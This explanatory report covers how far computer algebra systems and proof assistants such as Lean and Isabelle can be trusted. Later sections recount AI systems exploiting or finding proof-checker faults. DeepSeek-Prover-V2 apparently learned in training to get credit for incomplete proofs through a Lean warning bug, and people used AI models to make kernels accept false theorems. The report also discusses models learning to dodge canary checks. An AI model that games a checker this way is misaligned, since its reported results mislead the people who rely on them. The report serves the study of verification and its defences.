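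3. Maple factorises the remainder as −⅔ x (y² + x² − 1), and HOL confirms this by algebra.
4. The square of a sine plus the square of the cosine is always 1, so the bracket is zero and the two expressions are equal.
5. At t = 0 the proposed answer is 0, as it should be, and the fundamental theorem of calculus completes the proof.

HOL used Maple twice without relying on either answer being correct. A wrong factorisation would have failed at step 3, and a wrong integral at step 4 or 5, wasting a little time.

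Equations, factorisations and integrals suit this method because their answers are easy to test. It is harder to check that an answer is complete. If Maple returns only 0 and 1 as the solutions of x³ = x, both pass the test, but the test doesn't show that −1 is missing. Ballarin and Paulson met this problem when they used Isabelle to prove theorems about error-correcting codes. They needed to know that certain polynomials had no further factors and that a list of solutions to some equations was complete, and both facts are hard to establish from the answer alone.

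Ballarin and Paulson therefore decided to trust only selected parts of computer algebra. They couldn't tell which algorithms in a large system were safe, since a sound one might call a dubious simplifier. So they used Sumit, a small library whose algorithms had published proofs, and connected Isabelle directly to the routines they needed. This avoids systematic faults, such as the false root, but not programming errors. They accepted that risk because they saw no reason to expect more bugs in algebra software than in other programs, including provers. That argument is reasonable for mathematicians who meet bugs by chance, but much weaker if the questions come from a system that is looking for bugs.

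Better certificates have since reduced the need for such trust. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) lists several kinds of problem for which an unverified program can supply evidence for a proof assistant to check, including linear programming and problems like the control panel with 100 switches. *Deciding Univariate Polynomial Problems Using Untrusted Certificates in Isabelle/HOL* (2015) applies this approach to statements about polynomials in one variable. A tool such as Mathematica does the computationally heavy search and Isabelle checks the result, which in many cases is tens or hundreds of times faster than earlier methods. A proof assistant can check a certificate only if its library contains the necessary mathematics, and Isabelle's library needed a good deal of extra mathematics for this method.

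### Algebra inside a prover

Kaliszyk and Wiedijk went furthest, building a small algebra system inside the proof assistant HOL Light that looks like Maple or Mathematica. The user types an expression, and the system returns a simpler one, backed by a theorem that the two are equal. If the system can't prove that a simplification is correct, it doesn't make it.

The system is more careful than its commercial counterparts. When asked to simplify √(x²), it returns the absolute value of x, because x might be negative. It won't reduce x/x to 1, because x might be zero. Once the user adds the assumption that x is greater than 1, it reduces √(x²) to x and x/x to 1.

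The prototype also integrates xⁿ from 1 to 2 and returns the familiar formula with no condition attached. None is needed because every variable in HOL Light has a type, and here n is a natural number, so it can never be −1. The answer therefore covers fewer cases than the formula seems to, and n = ½, for example, would need another theorem.

Proving every step also takes time. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk expected their system to be slower than an ordinary one by a constant factor, though they hadn't measured the difference. Programmers would have to rebuild each algorithm so that it produced proofs along with answers, and Sarma and Hay estimate that the existing systems represent many hundreds of person-years of work. The program can also misread what the user typed and prove a correct theorem about the wrong expression. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk included a command that prints the theorems, so that users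 can see what the system has proved and under which assumptions.

### Rough confidence labels

Sarma and Hay suggest labelling as a middle course between checking everything and trusting everything. They start from a proof that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards. Isabelle and Maple produced it together, and neither could have done so alone. Isabelle handles the induction, the step from each number to the next, and Maple expands (x + 1)⁵ into x⁵ + 5x⁴ + 10x³ + 10x² + 5x + 1. The example raises the question of how much less a reader should trust the theorem because Maple did the expansion.

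They want simple answers that don't depend on new theory. For a long calculation, software could combine experts' judgments of the separate algorithms into one overall rating. They compare this to unit testing, where programmers run a program on a set of small examples. Such tests prove little, but they catch many mistakes and take far less work than formal verification.

The expansion of (x + 1)⁵ doesn't really need a reliability label, since a proof assistant can multiply out the brackets. Labels would matter more for results that are hard to check, but good ratings are also hardest to get for those results. Suppose a calculation has 20 steps and experts rate each as 99% reliable. If errors are independent, the whole calculation has about an 82% chance of being free of them. But the steps may all use the same simplifier, in which case they can fail together and 82% is a poor estimate.

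Experts can also rate only the weaknesses they know about. Before October 2013, they would probably have given the highest rating to computing the determinant of a matrix of whole numbers.

Sarma and Hay's suggestion to trust a result less when computer algebra was used early is a poor guide for proofs, because a false last step invalidates a proof as much as a false first one. A doubtful step matters if the conclusion depends on it, wherever it occurs in the proof.

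Durán and colleagues likewise advise using at least two systems, and in their own case a second system exposed the error. Yet their article also contains an integral for which Mathematica and Maple both returned zero, although the quantity being integrated is never negative and is almost always positive. The correct value is 4/π, about 1.27, which Lichtblau got from Mathematica by stating the range of one variable explicitly.

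Recording which theorems depend on an outside program is more useful than estimating the probability that the program is right. Isabelle can accept a result from such a program without proof and can mark the theorems that build on it. If someone later finds a fault in the program, mathematicians can identify the theorems that relied on it. The record remains accurate even if experts misjudged the program's reliability.

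### Links in use today

Recent links mostly follow Harrison and Théry. Lewis (2021) connected Lean and Mathematica in both directions. Lean can use Mathematica as an "untrusted oracle" that suggests how to proceed with a proof, and it verifies some of Mathematica's computations before relying on them. In the other direction, Mathematica users can import and display Lean's definitions and theorems to explore a library of proved mathematics. *A bi-directional extensible interface between Lean and Mathematica* places this link alongside Harrison and Théry's work and calls Ballarin and Paulson's approach more trusting.

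*Certifying Differential Equation Solutions from Computer Algebra Systems in Isabelle/HOL* (Hickman, Pardillo Laursen and Foster, 2021) applies the method to safety-critical machines whose software controls something physical. Proving that such a machine behaves safely often requires solving the differential equations that describe its motion. Mathematica or SageMath generates a candidate solution, and Isabelle certifies it. As with integrals, checking a solution by differentiating it and substituting it into the equation is usually much easier than finding it.

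Proof assistants also do some algebra themselves. Mathlib's "ring" procedure, for example, rearranges polynomial expressions and supplies a proof that the two sides are equal, much as Kaliszyk and Wiedijk's prototype does for its simplifications. It would expand (x + 1)⁵ without Maple. Lean's kernel then checks the proof, so a bug in "ring" can make it fail but can't turn a false identity into a theorem unless the kernel also has a bug.

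## What must be trusted when a proof assistant accepts a proof?

Most of the code in a proof assistant can contain mistakes without letting a false theorem through. Sarma and Hay call this architectural soundness. The trusted base is everything that must still work correctly for an accepted proof to establish the stated theorem.

### From text to accepted theorem

Here is a short theorem in Lean, with its proof:

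```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line states that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. The letter h stands for a proof that p and q both hold. The instructions after the word "by", which Lean users call tactics, build the new proof. The first tactic splits the goal into two parts, q and p. The other two prove those parts from the right and left halves of h.

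Lean processes this text in four steps:

1. The parser and the elaborator turn the first line into a formal statement. The elaborator is a large program that fills in whatever the text leaves implicit, such as which definition a symbol refers to.
2. The elaborator runs the tactics, which build a proof term. Here the term is a function that takes p, q and h and returns the pair ⟨h.right, h.left⟩.
3. The kernel works out what the term proves and compares it with the statement. Since h proves "p and q", h.right proves q and h.left proves p. The pair therefore proves "q and p", as required.
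4. Lean adds the theorem to its record of accepted results, where later proofs can use it, and the editor displays a tick.

In Lean's logic, every statement is a type and a proof of it is an object of that type. Checking a proof is therefore a form of type checking, which many programming languages use to prevent programs from adding a number to a piece of text.

If a faulty tactic put the two halves in the wrong order, the term would contain ⟨h.left, h.right⟩, which proves "p and q". The kernel would reject this because it doesn't match the statement, and the user would lose some time. In *To what extent is Lean4 itself verified?*, an online discussion from 2024, Mathlib's co-founder Mario Carneiro describes the kernel as "a kind of backup plan" for bugs in the much larger elaborator.

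But the elaborator also translates the theorem's statement, and the kernel cannot check whether that translation preserves the statement's meaning. If the elaborator gave the symbol ∧ some other meaning, the kernel would correctly check a theorem different from the one on the screen.

| Stage | Program | Result of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the statement | Parser and elaborator | Lean may prove something other than what the reader sees |
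| Building the proof term | Elaborator and tactics | The kernel rejects the term, or the term is a valid proof anyway |
| Checking the term | Kernel | Lean may accept a false theorem, and then any statement at all |
| Reporting the result | Editor and build tools | The user may believe in a proof that the kernel never accepted |

### Protected theorems and stored proofs

Lean's designers isolated the trusted part by having the system write out a proof term. An older design, which Robin Milner developed in the 1970s for the proof assistant Edinburgh LCF, does without one. HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle still use this design. Harrison (2005), in *The LCF approach to proof*, describes how to build such a system, which is to choose a strongly typed programming language, make "theorem" a protected type whose values only a few simple rules can create, and let users write whatever code they like on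 top.

A proof of the same theorem in this style is a series of function calls. The symbol ⊢ means that the right side follows from the left side.

1. The assumption rule creates the theorem p ∧ q ⊢ p ∧ q.
2. The rule for taking the right half turns this into p ∧ q ⊢ q.
3. The rule for taking the left half turns it into p ∧ q ⊢ p.
4. The joining rule combines these two results into p ∧ q ⊢ q ∧ p.

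Each line is a value of the type "theorem". If a programmer writes a tactic that tries to create the theorem 0 = 1 directly, the programming language will not run it, because code outside the kernel can create a theorem only by calling the kernel. Once step 4 has succeeded, the system can discard the earlier steps. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel write in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* that protected types ensure soundness and remove the need to store proofs.

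Discarding the steps saves a lot of memory but leaves nothing for an outsider to inspect. A proof assistant meets the stricter de Bruijn criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small, separate program can check, ideally one simple enough for a sceptic to write. The sceptic then doesn't have to trust the proof assistant. The criterion is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, whose Automath project began in the late 1960s. Peano Lab's course text *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* lists some practical advantages of proof terms, which people can print, store, replay later, and damage on purpose to test the checker. It also warns that either design can contain a faulty rule and so be unsound.

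Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, regards the LCF design as an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion rather than a way of meeting it. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022), he complains that the criterion's advocates treat systems that don't store proofs as morally inferior. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compares storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown.

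Paulson's more serious objection is to the size of the kernel. In set theory and in the simpler type theory of the HOL systems, developers start from a few axioms and derive everything else, including recursive functions and data structures such as lists and trees. Paulson compares the work to breaking rocks, but all of it happens outside the kernel, so a mistake in it can't create a contradiction. The designers of Lean and Rocq built such features into their kernels. Paulson links a number of past soundness bugs in Rocq to its kernel's handling of recursive functions. He advises anyone whose main concern is soundness to use HOL Light or HOL4.

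This is a good argument for a simple logic, but not against storing proofs. Metamath, which has a very short checker, stores every proof in full and also derives its mathematics from a few axioms. Stored proofs also help when the author of a proof may be hostile, because a user can give the finished proof to a checker that never runs any of the author's code. To recheck a proof in an ordinary LCF system, the user normally has to run the author's instructions again inside the prover.

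### The trusted base, part by part

| Part | What it has to do | Size or status in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and axioms | Allow no proof of a contradiction | Three standard axioms |
| Kernel | Apply the rules of the logic correctly | A couple of thousand lines of C++ in 2024 |
| Compiler and runtime | Turn the kernel's source code into a program that does what the code says, and manage its memory | Lean's own compiler was unverified in 2024 |
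| Operating system and hardware | Run that program and keep its files intact | Shared with everything else on the computer |
| File stating the theorem | Express the claim that the user has in mind | The statement and every definition it uses |

The kernel is much smaller than the mathematics it checks. One independent checker for Lean proofs has fewer than 5,000 lines, while Mathlib, according to Hales, has 2.5 million. An expert could read the checker in days, but ruling out every error in it is much harder.

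Most mathematicians already use Lean's three standard axioms without thinking about them. The first says that two statements are equal if each implies the other. The second, the axiom of choice, lets us pick a member of any nonempty collection. The third makes related objects equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. Users can also declare their own axioms, which might be false, so Lean has a command that lists the axioms any theorem depends on.

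A proof that uses native evaluation, a shortcut for long calculations, also relies on Lean's compiler being correct. The kernel accepts the result of running compiled code instead of working through the calculation by the rules of the logic. Since version 4.29, Lean has recorded a separate axiom for each such result, so anyone who lists a proof's axioms can see that it depends on the compiler.

Memory errors are harder to see. According to de Moura, Lean's strictest checking mode includes a version of the kernel with extra memory protection, which stops the program if memory is corrupted instead of letting it silently produce a wrong answer. Even with a formally verified kernel, he thinks any remaining faults are most likely to be in the compiler or runtime, including the code for arithmetic with very large whole numbers.

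### Could the logic itself contain a contradiction?

A perfect kernel would be useless if the rules it applied were contradictory. Mathematicians have used contradictory rules before. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself exactly when it isn't. Hales explains that mathematicians found two ways to avoid this contradiction. Ernst Zermelo's axioms for set theory don't allow such a set to be formed, and type theory makes it a syntax error even to describe one. Lean uses a modern type theory.

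To show that no subtler paradox remains, logicians translate Lean's logic into set theory. They interpret each type as a set and each proof as a member of the set for the statement it proves. A false statement becomes the empty set. They show that every rule of the logic holds under this interpretation. A proof of a contradiction in Lean would therefore give a member of the empty set, which is a contradiction in set theory. This relative consistency proof shows that Lean's logic is consistent if the set theory is.

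This set theory is somewhat stronger than the usual one, ZFC. Lean arranges its types in an infinite series of levels, and a type at one level can range over everything at the level below. Each level needs a set so large that the ordinary operations for building sets never lead outside it. The size of such a set is an inaccessible cardinal, and ZFC can't prove that any exist unless ZFC is inconsistent. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) cites Carneiro's earlier proof that Lean is consistent if ZFC remains consistent with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals added. Set theorists have worked with these cardinals for decades without finding a contradiction.

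That proof was about Lean 3. Lean 4's developers extended the kernel, and Carneiro writes that two of the changes affect the theory enough that the proof no longer applies directly. He also reports that a technical lemma in his earlier work was wrong, so a property he thought he had proved, that any two types of the same term must be equal, is a conjecture again. The consistency proof still holds because it can be done another way, but proving that a checker works correctly requires some form of the missing result. The theory behind a proof assistant mostly began as ordinary mathematics on paper, with the usual risk of mistakes.

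A consistent system can't prove its own consistency if it can express basic arithmetic and a computer program could list its axioms. This is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. It rules out the most obvious way to prove Lean's logic consistent without assuming anything about set theory, which is to write the proof within Lean's logic. A stronger system may be able to prove it, but its own consistency would then be in question, and the same theorem applies to it.

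Even if Lean proved its own consistency, the proof would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own consistency (the principle of explosion). The best available guarantee is therefore always conditional. The official Lean kernel checked the recent proof for one of Lean's verified kernels, and that proof also assumes that a set theory is consistent.

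Consistency is also weaker than truth. A consistent system could prove that a certain program eventually stops when it actually runs forever. Nobody could refute this by running the program, because however long it had run, it might still stop later. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (October 2026) partly addresses this worry by showing that Lean's logic proves the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers as ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Anyone who believes what that set theory implies about numbers should therefore also believe what Lean's logic implies about them.

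### Honest and possibly malicious proofs

How much of the trusted base a user needs to worry about depends on where the proof came from. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. An honest proof is a real attempt at a valid proof. The proof and the tactics behind it may contain mistakes, but it contains no code whose only purpose is to get around the system. A malicious proof contains code written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system.

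The manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Most are presumably valid, but the user can't rule out that the system that wrote them took a shortcut. For this reason, De Moura calls the soundness of the kernel "essential for AI safety" in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*.

The manual describes four checks, each stricter than the one before:

| Check | What it establishes | What the user still assumes |
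|---|---|---|
| Blue double ticks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof that follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports | The imported files are honest and use no unsound axioms |
| List of axioms | No proof is missing and nobody has added an axiom, including in earlier results that the theorem uses | The authors of the imported files are honest |
| lean4checker | The stored proofs pass when the kernel checks them again | Those authors are not "very cunningly malicious" |
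| Comparator | The proof establishes a statement that the user wrote separately | The statement is right and the checking tools work |

At every level, the user must also check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, because Lean can establish only that the statement has a proof.

A theorem can pass the first check and fail the second. Lean users can write "sorry" in place of a proof they haven't finished. If a theorem depends on a lemma whose proof is just "sorry", the theorem still gets its blue ticks, because it does follow from the lemma. When the user lists the theorem's axioms, the gap appears as an extra axiom.

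The manual treats the ticks as enough for everyday work and recommends running lean4checker routinely as part of a project's automated tests. It recommends always using the comparator for any proof that might be malicious, but also describes the comparator as necessary only in high-risk situations, such as marketplaces for proofs, competitions with large prizes and "unaligned AI". An earlier edition lists only the first two. The two pieces of advice about the comparator don't quite agree about an ordinary AI-written proof that nobody has read. Using the comparator seems right if anything important depends on the result.

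### What the comparator compares

A user who wants a proof writes a "challenge", a Lean file that states the theorem and has "sorry" where the proof should be. Another person or an AI system returns a "solution" that contains the same theorem with a proof. For example, the challenge might ask for a whole number called "large" and a proof that 37 is less than it. A solution could define "large" as 38 and prove that 37 is less than 38.

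Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's own documentation, describes how it judges the solution:

1. It builds both files inside a sandbox, which restricts what their code can do to the computer, and exports the results in a plain format.
2. It checks that the theorem in the solution is the same as the one in the challenge, including every definition that the statement uses, directly or indirectly.
3. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms that the user has permitted.
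4. It passes the exported proof to the kernel. The user can ask for several separately written kernels, and the manual says always to do so if the proof might be malicious.

The second step prevents a solution from passing if it proves a different statement from the one in the challenge. Suppose the challenge says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and the solution repeats those words but uses its own, looser definition of "prime". The two statements look the same, but the comparator rejects the solution because the definitions differ.

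The comparator doesn't check whether an answer is informative. If a challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in, the comparator checks that the definition has the right name and type, and that the proofs about it are valid. Suppose a user asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false, and wants a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to the answer. A solver could give "the Riemann hypothesis" as the answer, and the proof would be valid because every statement is equivalent to itself, but the user would learn nothing. According to the documentation, someone or something else must always check any definitions the solver supplied.

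The user also has to follow the instructions. The challenge and everything it imports must be trustworthy, and the user must not have built the solution earlier on the same computer, because its code could have altered the challenge. After a successful check, the manual lists these remaining assumptions:

- Lean's logic is sound.
- The comparator itself works correctly.
- The sandbox is secure.
- No single fault affects all the kernels used.
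- The challenge states the theorem correctly and isn't misleading.
- The user has met all the tool's requirements.

None of these assumptions requires the proof's author to be honest, which is what someone questioning an untrustworthy oracle would want. The user writes the challenge, and the author can make the check accept a false theorem only by finding a fault in the tools.

### How often did kernels fail under honest use?

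Before 2026, people seldom found such faults. Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. Lean's designers had kept that kernel simple, partly because of periodic news of soundness bugs in Rocq, then called Coq. Lean 4's developers extended the kernel to make it faster and introduced some soundness bugs in the process. Paulson writes that Isabelle has had a few soundness bugs, more than HOL Light and HOL4 but far fewer than certain other systems.

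These bugs seem to have done little damage to anyone's work. In a discussion on the Isabelle mailing list, Paulson wrote that he had never seen a soundness bug in a prover spoil a piece of work, but had seen many projects spoiled by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. Another contributor thought that most HOL systems, perhaps all of them, had at some stage contained errors in delicate operations such as substituting one expression for another.

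Carneiro argues that testing can't establish that a proof assistant is sound. Tests are good at catching common faults, but soundness bugs are rare and usually occur in situations the developer never thought to test. Ordinary users seldom reach those situations either, because they are trying to prove things they believe to be true. Many of them would also be suspicious of a proof that succeeded for no good reason.

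In another discussion on the same list, about a problem with how Isabelle handled definitions, Tjark Weber pointed out that proof assistants had developed among users who typically act in good faith. The low number of known bugs is therefore weak evidence about what a deliberate search would find. Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people found very few soundness bugs for many years, until powerful AI models became good at finding them.

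## Have AI systems found or used flaws in proof checkers?

Yes. In 2025 a language model trained to write Lean proofs got credit for unfinished proofs because Lean failed to warn that they were incomplete. In 2026 people using AI models found a series of faults in Lean and Rocq, several of which let a kernel accept a false theorem. When a model breaks a proof checker because someone asked it to, the result shows what the model can do, while a case where nobody asked shows what training can teach.

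### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

On 30 April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, two language models that write proofs in Lean. They have 671 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). DeepSeek trained them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a proof, software checks it, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

Jiang (2025) announced the results in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, an online discussion among Lean users. The larger model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection based on a hard American competition for undergraduates. Earlier systems had all solved far fewer. The smaller model also solved 13 problems that the larger one missed. DeepSeek presented this as a skill the smaller model discovered in training, because its proofs repeatedly used an unusual technique that the larger model never used.

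The next day Wang Jingting, who had been trying out the smaller model, noticed that the two sample proofs in DeepSeek's paper both contained a search command and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance. The command suggests library theorems that might help with the current step, and people are supposed to replace it with one of its suggestions. *LeanTree* (2025) explains that a proof that still contains the command is as incomplete as one that contains "sorry". Other users ran the two proofs and confirmed that they were incomplete. They found a third incomplete proof in DeepSeek's published solutions to miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems.

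Lean should have warned that these proofs had gaps. In a second discussion, *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, Zhu (2025) traced the missing warnings to the old version of Lean that DeepSeek used, which dropped error messages under certain conditions. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, called this a bad user-interface bug but not a soundness bug. The proofs never reached the kernel, so it had not accepted a false proof. Lean also never added the supposed theorems to its record of accepted results, which meant nobody could have used them to prove anything else.

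Several routine checks missed the problem. The editor showed no errors, and the build finished normally. Even lean4checker found nothing wrong, because there was no stored proof to recheck. Listing the theorem's axioms would have revealed the problem, because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed.

### Had the model learned to cheat?

Jason Rute, who works on AI for theorem proving, first described the case as an AI agent finding and exploiting a bug in Lean. The mathematician Patrick Massot objected that the main fault was in DeepSeek's own software, which didn't check whether the kernel had accepted the proof. Rute conceded that his description had been too sensational.

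Zhu changed position in the other direction. At first Zhu thought it was a coincidence that the search command appeared where Lean's warnings failed. But the smaller model's unusual technique turned out to be one of the fault's possible triggers, and the model had used it "completely out of the blue". Huajian Xin, who had worked on the prover's previous version, had never seen the search command in that version's proofs.

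One would expect this from reinforcement learning with a faulty checker. In a comment on Rute's *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (2025), a developer who goes by GasStationManager wrote that any model trained this way would use an exploit it came across, because "as far as it is concerned it is outputting correct proofs".

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether the model represented these proofs as false. Rute pointed out in GasStationManager's *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025) that outsiders hadn't seen the model's reasoning for them. The model might have treated the command as a legitimate step. The evidence supports the claim that training rewarded a way around the checker, but not that the model intended to deceive.

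In mid-2025 DeepSeek revised its paper to acknowledge that the smaller model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and added that the larger model's outputs showed no such behaviour. GasStationManager had doubts about the claim regarding the larger model, because the faulty miniF2F proof seemed to come from that model. DeepSeek had quietly removed the proof from the published solutions and lowered one entry in a table of the larger model's results from 18 solved problems to 17.

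The fault hardly changed the headline result. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, checked all 49 of the larger model's proofs with a stricter tool, and they passed. Two of the formal statements were easier than the original problems. With those corrected, the score was 47 out of 657, which was still a record.

### A habit that outlasted the bug

By the time anyone noticed DeepSeek's three proofs, Lean's developers had already released a version that removed the conditions behind them. Zhu found a variant that still worked, and the developers fixed it within days. But repairing the checker does not change a model that has already been trained. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, a study of proof search published in August 2026, ran the smaller DeepSeek model on the old version of Lean and examined its successes. One "solution" to a 1997 Putnam problem fell back on the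 search command after its other tactics had failed. A scan for the word "sorry" missed it, but a list of its axioms revealed the gap. When the researchers deleted the command, the proof no longer compiled.

The study attributes this to the same bug. It may instead be a closely related one, because here Lean did record the theorem, with an axiom in place of the missing proof. Either way, the model's earlier behavior had persisted.

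Other research groups had to allow for it. LeanTree, a tool for proof search, bans the command unless a user asks for it. *Prover Agent* (2025) stopped relying on the usual interface to check proofs, and reran the tests of another prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, to get trustworthy baseline scores.

GasStationManager's larger worry was that this kind of training rewards a model for breaking the proof checker and doesn't alert its developers when that happens. One proposed remedy is to plant "canaries", statements known to be false, among the training problems. If the model "proves" one, the checker has a fault. But developers who discarded every model caught this way might be left with models that had learned to avoid the canaries. Rute added that a language model might not attempt an obviously false statement, so a canary would have to look plausible.

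GasStationManager also asked two general-purpose models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, to read the faulty miniF2F proof without access to Lean. Both identified the search command as a gap, but both also rejected a different DeepSeek proof that had passed the strict checks. A reviewer that rejects good proofs can still flag suspicious ones, but it can't replace the checker.

### Searching for faults on purpose

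In March 2026 a researcher named Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of a falsehood in several proof checkers. The model found seven in Rocq. It found none in Lean's official kernel, but three in other programs that check Lean proofs. This doesn't establish that Lean's kernel was safer than Rocq's, because the model had better hints from experts for Rocq. Finding nothing is also weak evidence that Lean's kernel had no faults, and within five months people had found several.

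Patrick Hulin found the first of these with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a hostile program could make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process. Such a program already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The fault didn't affect anyone who used the comparator.

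### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1. A disproof would have to show that some number never reaches 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published what looked like such a disproof, written in Lean with AI assistance. It had no "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it. The checker nanoda, which Chris Bailey had written separately in another programming language, also accepted it, although Kumar's copy was a week out of date.

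Two unrelated faults made this possible. Lean's kernel skipped a check on part of certain complicated type definitions. Nanoda made that check, but the outdated version skipped a different one. De Moura describes the kernel fault as a mistake in the program, not a contradiction in Lean's logic. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda fault, and it had been repaired by the time the disproof appeared, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

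On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour and released a corrected version the same day. They warned in *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) that this fault, unlike Hulin's, could get past the comparator.

An author using Lean in the ordinary way would never have encountered the flaw, because Lean's elaborator would have rejected the faulty type definition before it reached the kernel. Some users therefore suggested restricting the features that let people send material directly to the kernel. De Moura called this misguided, because a hostile author could bypass the elaborator in other ways, and the kernel should be safe even when no other program has filtered its input.

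It is unclear how much of this the AI did, because the public accounts don't name the model or describe Kumar's instructions to it. The official notice credits Kumar with discovering the kernel fault. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post by two people who work with proof assistants, adds that Kumar used the fault "cheekily" to launch his company, which uses a rival checker, Candle, that he had helped to write and verify. On that account, Kumar knew that the disproof was false and expected people to find out. The post also says that anyone who reviewed the disproof could see that it was a cheat, and that Claude could too.

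The timing remains puzzling because the disproof combined a previously unreported fault in Lean with one in nanoda that Chen had reported only days before. Kumar believes this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. If it had, it needed to find only one new fault, which would make the disproof less impressive. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such faults had just become available. Hulin's discovery in the same week fits that suggestion, though two cases are little evidence.

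### OpenAI's searches

After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean developers examine the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, which led to six further repairs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on 10 August, sorts them by severity. Three fixed soundness faults, and a fourth may have. The other two fixed faults that weren't known to let the kernel accept anything false. Only one of the six faults could have misled someone using the comparator, and only if they relied on the official kernel alone, because nanoda caught all six.

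More followed within two weeks. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), dated 21 August, describes two more soundness faults in which OpenAI's unreleased models played a part:

- In one, the kernel's answer to a question could depend on which questions it had dealt with earlier. Selsam reported the fault using OpenAI's models, and an OpenAI agent then produced two different false proofs based on it. Nanoda rejected both.
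- In the other, the kernel could misjudge whether an expression was a statement. Nanoda accepted the false proof too. Selsam submitted a further false proof that OpenAI's models had generated, but the notes don't say who found the fault in the first place.

The second fault is more worrying. Kumar's disproof needed a separate weakness in each program, and updating either one would have stopped it. Here a false proof passed the current versions of two kernels written by different people. Lean's developers believed that a third kernel, Carneiro's Lean4Lean, did not have the fault.

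The same release fixed two weaknesses in software that the kernel relies on. One was a memory error that could occur on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, and the other was in an outdated library for arithmetic with very large numbers. The release notes do not credit an AI system with finding either. Any account of the summer should include both weaknesses, because listing only AI discoveries would suggest that people had stopped finding faults by other means.

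### A very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September the security company Trail of Bits was testing new instructions for reviewing code with GPT-5.6. The review found a mismatch in Lean between the formal definition of a text-handling function and the compiled version that runs. The company used this mismatch to write a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long, which the editor marked with blue ticks. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* compares it with the 13 million lines that Claude had needed the month before.

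The proof relied on native evaluation, not on a fault in the kernel. Its list of axioms included the extra one that Lean records when a proof does this. The ticks alone didn't show this, but anyone who followed the manual's advice would have noticed it.

The developers proposed a repair about 90 minutes after Trail of Bits reported the fault and adopted it about three hours after the report. That repair dealt with the danger to the computer's memory, but making the two versions of the function agree took five days. Every stable release up to 4.33.1 had the fault, so the August repairs did not remove it.

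### Which of these did anybody ask for?

| Date | People and AI system | What happened | Had anybody asked for faults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | DeepSeek, training DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | At least three unfinished proofs counted as solved | No |
| March 2026 | Stérin, with Claude Opus 4.6 | Seven proofs of a falsehood in Rocq and three in unofficial Lean checkers | Yes |
| July 2026 | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | A soundness bug in Lean's kernel | Not stated |
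| July 2026 | Kumar, with an unnamed model | A false disproof passed Lean's kernel and an old version of nanoda | Kumar used the fault knowingly; the instructions aren't public |
| July and August 2026 | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Six kernel repairs, then false proofs based on two more faults | Yes for the first six; not stated for how the later faults came to light |
| September 2026 | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | A mismatch between Lean's compiled code and its definitions | The company was reviewing code |

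The 2026 cases are good evidence that current models, working with people who know the subject, can find faults in kernels that experts had written to be small and had examined for years. Sarma and Hay had expected this of a system far more capable than its users.

The cases are poor evidence of how often a model would succeed. Apart from Stérin's failure with the official Lean kernel, people have mostly reported successes. They haven't said how many attempts they made, how much computing time they used or how many supposed faults were false alarms. It is also unclear how much credit belongs to people such as Selsam and Kumar, who knew where a kernel was likely to be weak.

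There is much less evidence about training. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* presents the three DeepSeek proofs as a warning for every prover trained by reinforcement learning, and the cheating that LongCat-Flash-Prover learned in training supports the warning. But in both cases the model got past software around the kernel. Nobody has published a case in which training alone, with no request from a person, led a model to exploit a fault in the kernel itself.

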